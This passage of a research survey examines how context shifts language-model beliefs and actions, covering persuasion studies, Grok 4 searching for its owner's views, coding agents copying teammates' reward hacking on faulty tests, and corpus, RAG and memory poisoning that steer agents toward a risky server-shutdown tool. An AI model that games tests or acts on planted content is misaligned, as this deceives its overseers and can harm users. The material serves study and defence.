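| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
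| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The debate and persuasion figures come from moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests on which the models held opposing positions, so they probably overstate how easily GPT-5 would change its position on an ordinary question. In the persuasion tests, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated positions within the first few rounds, but their behavior kept changing as the conversation continued.

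The reading and research experiments used 51 political questions. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its answers on average across 14 works, but the effect varied widely by work. It changed 51 percent after reading Scruton's *Conservatism* and 16 percent after Machiavelli's *The Prince*. Conservative works generally had more effect than progressive ones, probably because the models already leaned progressive and had more room to move the other way. Research changed stated beliefs less than reading did. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books, partly for copyright reasons.

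It isn't clear what in the books changed the answers. The researchers hid the sentences most closely related to ten of the survey topics and repeated the test. With conservative works, Grok 4 changed 90 percent of its answers on these topics, both when it read the full text and when the 200 most relevant sentences for each topic were hidden. The researchers conclude that a book's overall framing matters more than specific information in it. But Grok 4 also changed 77 percent of its answers when it read only the ten most relevant sentences, so the framing and the specific information each seem to be enough alone. The reading prompt also asked for a summary that would "fully capture the spirit of the document". After writing one, a model may keep answering in the same spirit without having accepted the author's arguments.

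### Does behavior change more than stated belief?

GPT-5 after research is the most striking case in the table. Its stated position changed on 1.7 percent of questions (less than one in 51), but its choices changed in 9.9 percent of tasks (about four in 39). After reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated position changed on 13.0 percent of questions and its choices changed in 25.6 percent of tasks. Taken at face value, these results suggest that an auditor who only asked the models for their opinions would have missed much of the change. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, warns that an agent could deny any change in its position while making different choices.

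But the models may simply have been inconsistent. Geng and colleagues did not measure how often an answer changes when a model repeats a question or task with nothing in between. If a model chooses one of two options with probability *p*, two independent attempts will differ with probability:

Pr(answers differ) = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For a model that makes its usual choice 95 percent of the time, this comes to 9.5 percent, close to GPT-5's figure. At 85 percent, it comes to 25.5 percent, close to Gemini's. The behavior tasks also allow more random variation than a choice between two statements, because the model must write out a decision or use tools, and the judge must then interpret the result.

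The statistical tests don't resolve this. *The malleable mind* cites them as evidence that the shifts aren't noise, but they compare the rate of change with zero. A rate of change can't be negative, so any inconsistency will raise it above zero.

The direction of the changes is more informative, because random changes tend to cancel out. After GPT-5 researched conservative works, its share of conservative choices moved by only 0.8 percentage points. Gemini changed between 23 and 33 percent of its actions after each of the 14 works, whether the author was Edmund Burke or Marx. Both patterns look more like the models choosing inconsistently than being persuaded by what they read.

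Conservative works, by contrast, changed 48 percent of Grok 4's actions on average, and the share of its choices that were conservative rose by 39 points, which inconsistency can't explain. The paper's figures conflict on whether Grok's behavior changed more than its stated beliefs. The summary table gives 23.3 percent for behavior after reading, which would mean behavior changed less, but the separate results for the 14 works average 32.5 percent, which would mean it changed more.

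GPT-5 also reversed itself in response to argument more often than chance can explain. It did so on 72.7 percent of questions, and the formula never gives more than 50 percent. Claude's gap after debate, between 24.9 percent for stated belief and 40.0 percent for behavior, is less certain. For GPT-5 and Claude, the choice of persuasion technique detectably affected stated belief but not behavior, as we would expect if the behavior measure were noisier. Models probably do sometimes act on changes that they don't report, but these experiments can't establish how often.

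### What newer models do with ordinary context

Experiments on newer models have included the missing control. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before test questions. They asked each question 20 times with the nonsense and 20 times without it, estimated how much the results would differ by chance, and subtracted that from the observed change.

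GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of four sets of questions, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. After the correction, its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 1.4 to 4.9 points. In the worst-affected tenth of questions, its accuracy fell by up to 12 points, and Mistral Large 3's fell by up to 53. Random web pages had similar effects on GPT-5.4. These models used little or no reasoning before they answered, and more reasoning partly reduced the problem. A before-and-after study of reading therefore needs one control in which the model reads nothing and another in which it reads irrelevant text of the same length.

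Even repetition can change a model's answers if the earlier answers stay in the context. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models repeatedly answered the same multiple-choice question, and their answers drifted at first and then settled. Hu, Luo and colleagues, in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, likewise found that repeating a claim in the context doesn't push a model's predictions further indefinitely.

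A model's earlier decisions can also influence its next one. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, make yes-or-no judgments about code, forum comments and meals. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 others, with about 90 percent of the earlier answers going the same way. The test ran ten times in each condition. On average, the earlier answers shifted the next one in their direction by about five percentage points. The effect was about twice as large on items the model already judged inconsistently, and 50 earlier items had no more effect than 5. About 7 percent of responses were too unclear to score, and the effect would almost disappear under the least favorable assumption about them.

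Longer sessions can also change a model's manner. *ContextEcho* (2026) tests this by saving the context at different points in real coding sessions and asking the same model unrelated questions from each point. After hours of debugging, a model asked about its favorite programming language could give an answer very different from its usual cautious, impersonal one. None of these experiments repeats the political reading test on a newer model. They suggest that irrelevant or routine text usually has a small effect on average, but can have a large effect on the answer to a particular question.

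*To Manipulate or Not* (2026) studies debates between newer models and distinguishes the stance a model takes in the conversation from the position it reports when asked. A model can concede an argument without changing its reported position by the same amount. Both measures cover only what the model says, so they don't show what it would do with a tool.

### Grok 4 searches for itself

A model with web access chooses some of what it reads, and facts about itself can influence that choice. On July 11, 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer about which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict (Willison, *Grok*, 2025). Before answering, the model searched the social network X for posts on the subject by Elon Musk, who owns xAI, the company that makes Grok.

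xAI confirmed the behavior in a statement on July 15. In the passage that BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* quotes, the company explains that the model reasons that "as an AI it doesn't have an opinion". Because it knows that xAI made it, it then looks for what the company or Musk has said, in order to align itself with the company. Willison's test confirms the search, but the explanation of the model's reasoning is xAI's own.

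The same statement described a second problem. Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the web when users asked for one. The model's own past output became a source about its identity, because the search turned up "a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler,'" according to the part of the statement in MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*.

One of these failures began with a true fact. xAI did make Grok 4, but the model wrongly concluded that it should therefore share its owner's opinions. In the other, the model found a joke surname on the web and treated it as an answer. Neither failure required anyone to retrain the model or deliberately deceive it, and a questionnaire about its values with web search turned off would probably have missed both.

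xAI's response was to put more text in the context. Willison (2025) reproduced the new lines of the system prompt, which tell Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Another line says that outside sources about its identity and preferences "cannot be trusted". An earlier revision of the prompt, which The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reported on July 13, had said that a fix to the underlying model was also on the way.

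### Agents that see a teammate cheat

Agents in teams read each other's output, which can change what they think the rules are in practice. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions were not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

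Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate submitted in the previous round. The system labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

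Other models varied widely in a separate experiment. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Claude model or setting. Vaid also cites an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

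#### A fact about the rules, or an example to copy?

An agent that sees an accepted cheat gets both evidence that the system tolerates cheating and a working method for passing a test that no honest solution can pass. Vaid tried to separate the two by changing what the agents saw. The rows below come from three experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
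|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| No example, only a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A cheat with the label "accepted" | 96% |
| The same cheat, plus a line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance and penalized the agent | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |

The second row is the best evidence that a fact can lead agents to cheat without an example, because those agents had none to copy. However, the sentence only describes how the system decides what to accept. It doesn't permit cheating, and the instructions still included the rule against it. The agents may have concluded that nobody would enforce the rule, or that acceptance mattered more than the rule. OpenAI's o3 checkpoints responded similarly to beliefs about their grader.

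The agents' response to other facts supports this explanation. When Vaid kept the example and its label in the accepted record but added a note that the test was faulty, cheating fell from 86 to 44 percent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 percent for Luna. In another experiment, 14 percent of Luna agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail and none cheat, compared with no agents when the record was empty.

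The bottom two rows suggest that the example itself also matters. A rejected cheat is poor evidence that cheating is allowed, yet a third of agents cheated after seeing one. Every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote its own code, so the agents were not simply pasting a teammate's. Vaid also looked for a signal of permission inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means being told that cheating is allowed, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabeled one 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this comparison adds little evidence.

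The agents probably responded to both the facts and the example. The effect of the facts is easier to isolate, while the example seems to make cheating more likely even when the facts discourage it. A researcher could measure the two effects more cleanly by telling some agents that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, without showing them the code, and showing other agents the code without saying whether it had passed. In either case, testing each agent alone would have been misleading about how the team would behave.

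#### What carries over to the next task

Agents that saw a cheat accepted on one problem were also more likely to cheat later in the same conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if it had not. The increase therefore depended mostly on having the full conversation.

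In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbors on one problem even though the system labeled nothing as accepted. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Context can therefore influence agents strongly and still stop influencing them once it is gone, though memory systems are designed to keep some of it.

### How memory carries the effect into later sessions

A stored note is usually shorter than the conversation it came from. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing can make a memory less accurate, because each summary discards some detail. A note that a user chooses the cheapest flight on personal trips could become "prefers the cheapest option", and an agent might then apply it when choosing a hospital's backup system.

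Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested for mistakes of this kind. They wrote 105 professional tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, and gave each model five or six memories about the user's private life. In one task, the agent has to choose between "quick" and "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalog. One of its memories is that the user likes to skim novels, which is true but irrelevant to the catalog.

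Each task had settings where a poor choice could cause harm. The researchers recorded the share of these settings that a model changed for the worse compared with a run that had no memories. They did this once with memories that expressed a trait such as impatience or thrift, and once with neutral memories of similar length. The measure of drift is the difference:

Δ = *r*(biased memories) − *r*(neutral memories)

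Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, biased memories degraded between 38 and 83 percent of the settings, compared with between 5 and 12 percent for neutral memories. Because of the neutral condition, we can attribute the difference to the content of the memories, which was not possible in the political reading experiments.

Some of the effect came from words shared between the memory and the task, as when a memory mentioned "economy" travel and the task had a setting with an "economy" option. When the researchers swapped the memories between tasks so that no words matched, the drift fell from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4, but only from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Drift also remained when three widely used memory systems selected what to store. These systems often removed the personal context of a preference and saved it as a general instruction, so the stored memory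 no longer showed that the preference didn't apply to the task.

These rates are a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen in real use, because the researchers had a model rewrite each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible, and kept the version that produced the most. Drift also occurs with real tools, not just invented ones. The researchers scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10 percent as having settings that a user's personality might influence. In a sample, they caused drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 others.

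Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of settings in which it performed worse from 50 percent to 33 percent, still above the 7 percent seen with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every biased memory from the benchmark, where no personal information was relevant. But in 50 cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, it discarded 39 percent of the relevant ones. In one of these cases, the task is to plan a meal, and the memory that the user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer is relevant because it suggests that the user is a vegetarian.

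## What happens when someone plants false documents for a model to find?

An attacker can change a model's behavior by planting false documents where its retrieval system will find them, which researchers call corpus poisoning. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, its prompt or the user's question. For example, if someone adds a forged recall notice to the folder that the pharmacy chain's assistant searches, the assistant may stop recommending a safe tablet.

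Most research on attacking RAG systems concerns attackers who plant content for the model to find. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 studies mainly about attacks, and in 42 of them the attacker plants content before retrieval begins.

### From the document to the action

The forged notice has to pass through several stages before it changes anything. During indexing, the system splits each document into short passages, called chunks, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a customer asks about the tablet, the system converts the question in the same way and compares it with the chunks:

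score(*q*, *c*) = sim(*f*(*q*), *f*(*c*))

*q* is the question, *c* is a chunk, *f* is the embedding model, and sim measures how alike two vectors are. The system keeps the chunks with the highest scores. Many systems then use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each chunk, and keep only the best few. The remaining chunks enter the context. The model still has to believe the notice over whatever else it has read or learned, and the new belief has to change what it does.

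Ordinary retrieval and reranking select documents by relevance without checking whether they are true, and a forged recall notice is as relevant to a question about the tablet as a real one.

The chance that the notice changes an action is the product of three probabilities:

P(changed action) = P(retrieved) · P(believed | retrieved) · P(acted on | believed)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the system retrieves the notice for 60 percent of relevant requests, the model believes it in 70 percent of those cases, and the belief changes the action in 30 percent of the cases where the model holds it. The chance of a changed action is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.126, or about 13 percent. A researcher who measured only retrieval would correctly report 60 percent, and one who measured only answers would correctly report 42 percent (0.6 × 0.7), but neither figure is the chance of a changed action.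 The product can't exceed its smallest factor, here 30 percent, and even perfect retrieval would raise it only to 21 percent.

A 13 percent chance of failure can still matter a great deal, because the notice stays in the folder and can affect later requests. If ten requests each had an independent 12.6 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.874¹⁰, or about 74 percent. Real requests aren't independent, since similar questions tend to retrieve the same chunks, so the assistant would probably fail repeatedly on some questions and never on others.

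### False facts and hidden instructions

The forged notice might state that the manufacturer recalled the tablet on Monday. Or it might contain a command to ignore the assistant's other instructions and warn customers against the tablet. Hiding a command in text that a model will read is called prompt injection. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, lists it separately from corpus poisoning.

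A filter for prompt injection looks for text that gives the model orders. There is no good reason for a recall notice to include such an order, so it is suspicious whatever its subject. A false statement, however, has the same form as a true one. To reject it, the filter would need information about whether the manufacturer had really recalled the tablet. Xu and colleagues similarly warn that detecting prompt injection doesn't by itself prevent corpus poisoning.

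Looking for strange writing doesn't help much either. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether planted passages could be detected by their perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A threshold that caught most planted passages also caught a large share of genuine ones. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), human raters flagged 14.7 percent of planted documents and 7.3 percent of genuine ones as suspicious. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a modest difference.

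Some texts are both a claim and an instruction. A forged policy stating that staff must refuse returns of the tablet misstates the company's rules and also tells the assistant what to do. A filter might catch it, but would then risk rejecting the company's real policies too.

### Five false passages among millions

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Zou and colleagues. They used three public collections, each with 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages from Wikipedia or the web. For each collection, they chose 100 questions with definite answers, picked a wrong answer to each question, and planted five passages supporting that answer. The attacker knew the questions but could not see the collection or query the model.

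The system retrieved five passages for each question and gave them to PaLM 2, a Google model. PaLM 2 gave the planted answer to 97 percent of questions from Natural Questions, 99 percent from HotpotQA and 91 percent from MS-MARCO. Without the planted passages, it answered between 70 and 83 percent of the questions correctly.

A routine accuracy test would probably have missed the attack. In a test of 1,000 other questions from Natural Questions, the planted passages were retrieved for 0.3 percent and changed none of the answers.

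These conditions favored the attacker. Because the system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, the model usually saw almost only planted passages. Its prompt also told it to answer from the retrieved passages, so it may have given some of the false answers because it was following that prompt. To isolate the second factor, belief, Zou and colleagues fixed how many of the five retrieved passages were false. The table shows how often the model gave the planted answer.

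| False passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One false passage led the model to give the planted answer about half the time, even alongside four genuine passages. A genuine passage can be on the right subject without containing the answer, so the false passage may sometimes have been the only one that answered the question. The result therefore doesn't show that the model preferred one source to four that contradicted it.

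When the researchers planted passages that closely matched a question but made no false claim, the system retrieved them every time but gave the wrong target answer to only 2 to 6 percent of questions. They also planted instructions to give the target answer. On Natural Questions, these worked on 62 percent of questions, compared with 97 percent for false facts, but the system also retrieved the instructions less often. On HotpotQA, where it retrieved both kinds almost every time, instructions worked on 93 percent of questions and false facts on 99 percent. Models seem to be about as vulnerable to a false fact as to a planted instruction, at least when the instruction concerns the same question.

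The reported success rate also depends on what counts as a success. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the planted answer appeared anywhere in the reply. In one case, GPT-4 replied that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours. This counted as a success, although the model clearly hadn't been fooled. Such cases were uncommon, and the researchers got similar totals when they checked the replies by hand. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires the reply to contain the false answer and omit the true one.

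PaLM 2 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. Newer models may still be vulnerable, though, because a model can't use its training to recognize a false report of last week's events.

### One document, or one claim spread over several

Planting five coordinated documents may be hard. *DenialRAG* (2026) argues that a single document is a more realistic threat, because an attacker might be able to edit one public paragraph or one entry in a company's knowledge base but not several. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) had already limited the attacker to one text per question.

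*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested single false documents presented as updates to what people previously believed. Four small open-weight models gave the planted answer to 86 to 91 percent of questions from Natural Questions, where the attack worked best, and 61 to 63 percent of those from MS-MARCO, where it worked least well.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a large system. Lu and colleagues kept only the genuine passages linked to their 100 questions, rather than searching the full collections. That left 115 to 127 passages for Natural Questions, just over one per question, and 9,139 for MS-MARCO, about 91 per question. Attacks succeeded less often on MS-MARCO, as we would expect if genuine passages compete with the planted one, although the collections also differ in other ways. *SilentRetrieval* also found that retrieval and false answers generally became less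 frequent as the collection grew.

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested retrieval alone, without having a model answer questions, on two collections of several thousand scientific and medical documents. When the retriever matched documents by both words and meaning, a single planted document reached the top ten results for 100 percent of queries in one collection and 89 percent in the other.

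The attacker didn't need to know the whole query. On 162 longer scientific queries, an attacker who knew two random words from the query could get at least one of five planted documents into the top ten 39.5 percent of the time. Knowing four words raised this to 89.5 percent. Even with five planted documents, though, the system still retrieved genuine evidence for just over half the queries in each collection.

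Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, divided each false claim among five documents, none of which looked malicious alone. They tested the attack in 108 configurations, varying the questions, retriever, number of documents retrieved, databases and model. It relied on weak signals adding up across documents, not on one dominant document. The attack became more effective as the system retrieved more documents, because more of the pieces then appeared together. Stronger retrievers and clean databases reduced its influence.

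This seems to conflict with Zou and colleagues, who found that retrieving more passages weakened their attack. Its success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41 percent when the system retrieved 50 passages. The results probably differ because the two studies tested different numbers of passages. Pereira and colleagues retrieved at most five documents, so each additional one could be another piece of the false claim. Zou and colleagues retrieved far more passages than they had planted, so most of the extras were genuine.

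Spreading a false claim across documents also makes it harder to catch. A reviewer who reads the five documents separately may find nothing to remove, because the false conclusion is persuasive only when the model reads them together.

### Poison that fails after retrieval

Many experiments have the model read whatever the retriever ranks highest. Real systems often split documents into chunks and rerank them first, which can make planted documents much less effective. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on planted documents of the kind Zou and colleagues had used. With a retriever alone, the models gave the planted answer 84 to 93 percent of the time. With chunking and reranking, they did so only 12 to 17 percent of the time and were usually about as accurate as they were without an attack.

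One explanation is that chunking can separate the part of a document that matches the question from the part that makes the false claim. Nie and colleagues measured how much of a planted document's relevance survived:

retention = (highest score of any chunk) / (score of the whole document)

A value near 1 means at least one chunk matches the question as well as the full document does. With chunks of 128 characters, the median for these planted documents was 0.32. The reranker reliably promoted a chunk only at values of about 0.70 or more. Rerankers also rank passages higher when they answer the question directly, so a chunk that merely resembles the question tends to drop out.

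The protection didn't last once the attacker planned for the whole pipeline. Documents that Nie and colleagues adapted to chunking and reranking succeeded more than 88 percent of the time in their main test, and between 70 and 86 percent of the time with the shortest chunks. In the main test, the attacker could experiment on openly available models similar to the system's own, which may not be possible against a private system.

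The drop to between 12 and 17 percent may also be specific to these pipelines. Zou and colleagues tried their original passages on two designs that assess retrieved text before relying on it, and the attack still succeeded 73 to 87 percent of the time. So using a reranker or resisting an older attack doesn't show that a company's system is safe.

### Planted records in an agent's memory

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document found in a routine web search could corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Both the search and the later session may look normal.

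Memory adds a stage at the beginning, because the agent has to store the claim before it can retrieve it:

P(changed action) = P(written) · P(retrieved | written) · P(believed | retrieved) · P(acted on | believed)

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested these stages on six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user shared a document that caused the assistant to store a false record about the user, such as a preference for uploading exported files to a particular address. The researchers then started a new session without the document and gave the agent a task in a simulated workplace. Half the tasks were related to the planted record.

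| Stage, for records meant to change an action | Related task | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|
| Memory system retrieves the record | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent acts on the record once it is in the context | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| Whole attack succeeds, including writing | 3–66% | 0–5% |

The ranges show the variation across models. The last row varies widely, largely because some models rarely stored the record. When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.4 stored 97 percent of the records meant to change an action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5 percent. Claude still acted on 60 percent of the records placed in its context for related tasks. Multiplying its rates gives 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 4 percent, close to the lowest result for the whole attack. Claude was protected mainly because it rarely stored the records, which would help little against someone who could write to the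 memory directly.

This is only partly an experiment on false facts, because the document used instruction-like text to get the record stored. A prompt injection filter might stop the attack at that point. Once the record is in memory, it looks like an ordinary user preference, and the agent acts on it as it would on a real one.

*MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on three sets of tasks, with three planted records among 300 genuine ones in the agents' memory. The planted records looked like technical facts, incident reports and company policies. In one type of task, an agent should diagnose a faulty server process but also has a risky tool that shuts the server down immediately. On average, the memory system retrieved at least one planted record in 90 to 94 percent of tasks. The agents chose the risky tool in 50 to 86 percent of tasks, depending on the model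 and the set of tasks.

Averaged over the models, agents that retrieved a planted record chose the risky tool in roughly 65 to 83 percent of cases, assuming that no agent chose it without retrieving one. The true effect may be smaller, because some agents might have shut down the server anyway, and the main results compare the attack with other attacks, not with agents whose memory was clean. The policy records also recommended a course of action, so they were closer to instructions than a false statistic would be.

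The effect weakened as the memory filled with genuine records, but with 2,000 of them, the agents still chose the risky tool in 43 percent of tasks. Planting the records through ordinary conversation instead of writing them directly into memory lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points on average.

Other experiments also found that models don't always act on the planted records they store. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), attackers got their records into memory 98 percent of the time on average, but the records influenced later behavior only 60 percent of the time. The lowest rate for any combination of model and memory system was 28 percent. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) attributes the high rates reported for an earlier memory attack largely to idealized settings. Those rates were over 95 percent for storage and over 70 percent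 for later success on most datasets.

### What a published success rate measures

Researchers often report an "attack success rate" as their main result, but they define it differently. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) counts only whether a malicious instruction reaches memory. Its "retrieval success rate" is the share of stored instructions that influence a later response, which other researchers would call use. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) defines success separately for writing, retrieval and use, and uses retrieval success only to find where an attack failed.

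| Measurement | What counts as success | Factors it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sung and colleagues | A planted document reaches the top ten | Retrieved |
| Zou and colleagues, with a fixed number of false passages | The model gives the planted answer | Believed |
| Zou and colleagues, main result; Lu and colleagues; Nie and colleagues | The model gives the planted answer | Retrieved and believed |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, usage rate for actions | The agent acts on a record already in its context | Believed and acted on |
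| Zhang and colleagues, direct planting | The agent chooses the risky tool | Retrieved, believed and acted on |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, whole attack on actions | The agent acts on a record it stored from a document | Written, retrieved, believed and acted on |

Most of the evidence on planted documents, as opposed to planted memories, covers only the answers models give. Zou and colleagues tested an agent that ran its own searches, and it gave the planted answer to between 52 and 72 percent of questions. But the agent's final step was still to answer a question, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would do with access to a payment system or a server.

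For some products, the third factor is close to 1 because the model's answer is also its action, as when a customer asks the pharmacy assistant whether the tablet is safe. But an agent that manages the pharmacy's stock might repeat the forged notice when asked and still reorder the tablet, or it might check with the manufacturer first.

The memory experiments are the best evidence that planted text can change actions, but they also have limits. Zhang and colleagues tested single tool choices, and Pulipaka and colleagues used a simulated workplace. Chu's survey of 116 papers, which runs to April 2026, found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. We therefore have fairly good measurements of how often planted documents produce false answers in tests, but much weaker evidence of how often they would make a working agent do something harmful.

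## What else changes when a fact is edited directly in the weights?

A planted document works only if a system later retrieves it. Someone with a copy of the weights can instead edit them to change what the model recalls. Knowledge editing aims to change one of the model's answers without changing any others. In experiments so far, the edited model usually gives the new answer, but other answers often change too, and the model often fails to draw the conclusions that follow from the new fact.

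### How ROME changes one fact

The standard method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity. They then scrambled the name of the subject, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Finally, they restored one piece of the original activity at a time to see which pieces raised that probability again.

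Some of the most useful pieces were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring a single one recovered up to 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately, rather than from attention, which moves information between tokens.

Meng and colleagues therefore treat part of a feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. A key is a vector that represents the subject, and a value is the vector the layer returns for that key. The layer's weights form a matrix *W*, and looking up a key *k* means calculating *Wk*. ROME replaces *W* with a new matrix Ŵ that returns a chosen value *v*ₑ for the edited key *k*ₑ and disturbs other keys as little as possible:

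Ŵ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ*k*ₑ)

The editor finds *k*ₑ by averaging the layer's activity over about 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. An optimizer searches for a *v*ₑ that makes the model output the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model categorizes the subject. *C*, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, records how strongly the components of the layer's keys vary together, and *C*⁻¹ is its inverse. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is a column that points from the old value to the new one, scaled so that the edited key returns exactly *v*ₑ. The edit is called "rank-one" because the whole change to *W* is one column multiplied by one row.

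### Why related facts shift

The formula also gives the effect on every other key. For any key *k*, the value the layer returns changes by:

Ŵ*k* − *Wk* = *s*(*k*) · (*v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ), where *s*(*k*) = (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)

The fraction *s* equals 1 for the edited key. Every other key gets some share of the same edit unless it has no overlap with *k*ₑ, as measured by *C*⁻¹.

In a two-dimensional example, *W* and *C* are both the identity matrix. The edit changes the value for the key (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a difference of (−1, 1). A second subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives a share of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 of that difference, so its value unintentionally changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). A third subject with the key (0, 1) has a share of 0, so its value doesn't change.

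A better estimate of *C* helps, but it shifts part of the side effect to another subject. Suppose the two components tend to rise together, so that *C* has 1s on its diagonal and 0.5 in the other two places. The second subject's share then falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but the third subject, which the edit didn't affect before, now moves by half the edit in the opposite direction. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have much more room to avoid other keys, but subjects that the model represents in similar ways will probably still overlap. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise proposes that correlations between a model's internal representations are the main source of an edit's side effects.

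A small shift in a value doesn't necessarily change an answer, so the damage has to be measured. Meng and colleagues made thousands of false edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time, such as changing the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. They then asked about similar subjects whose answers should not have changed. The true answer was more probable than the newly inserted one for 75.4 percent of these questions, down from 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced the figure to 40.4 percent.

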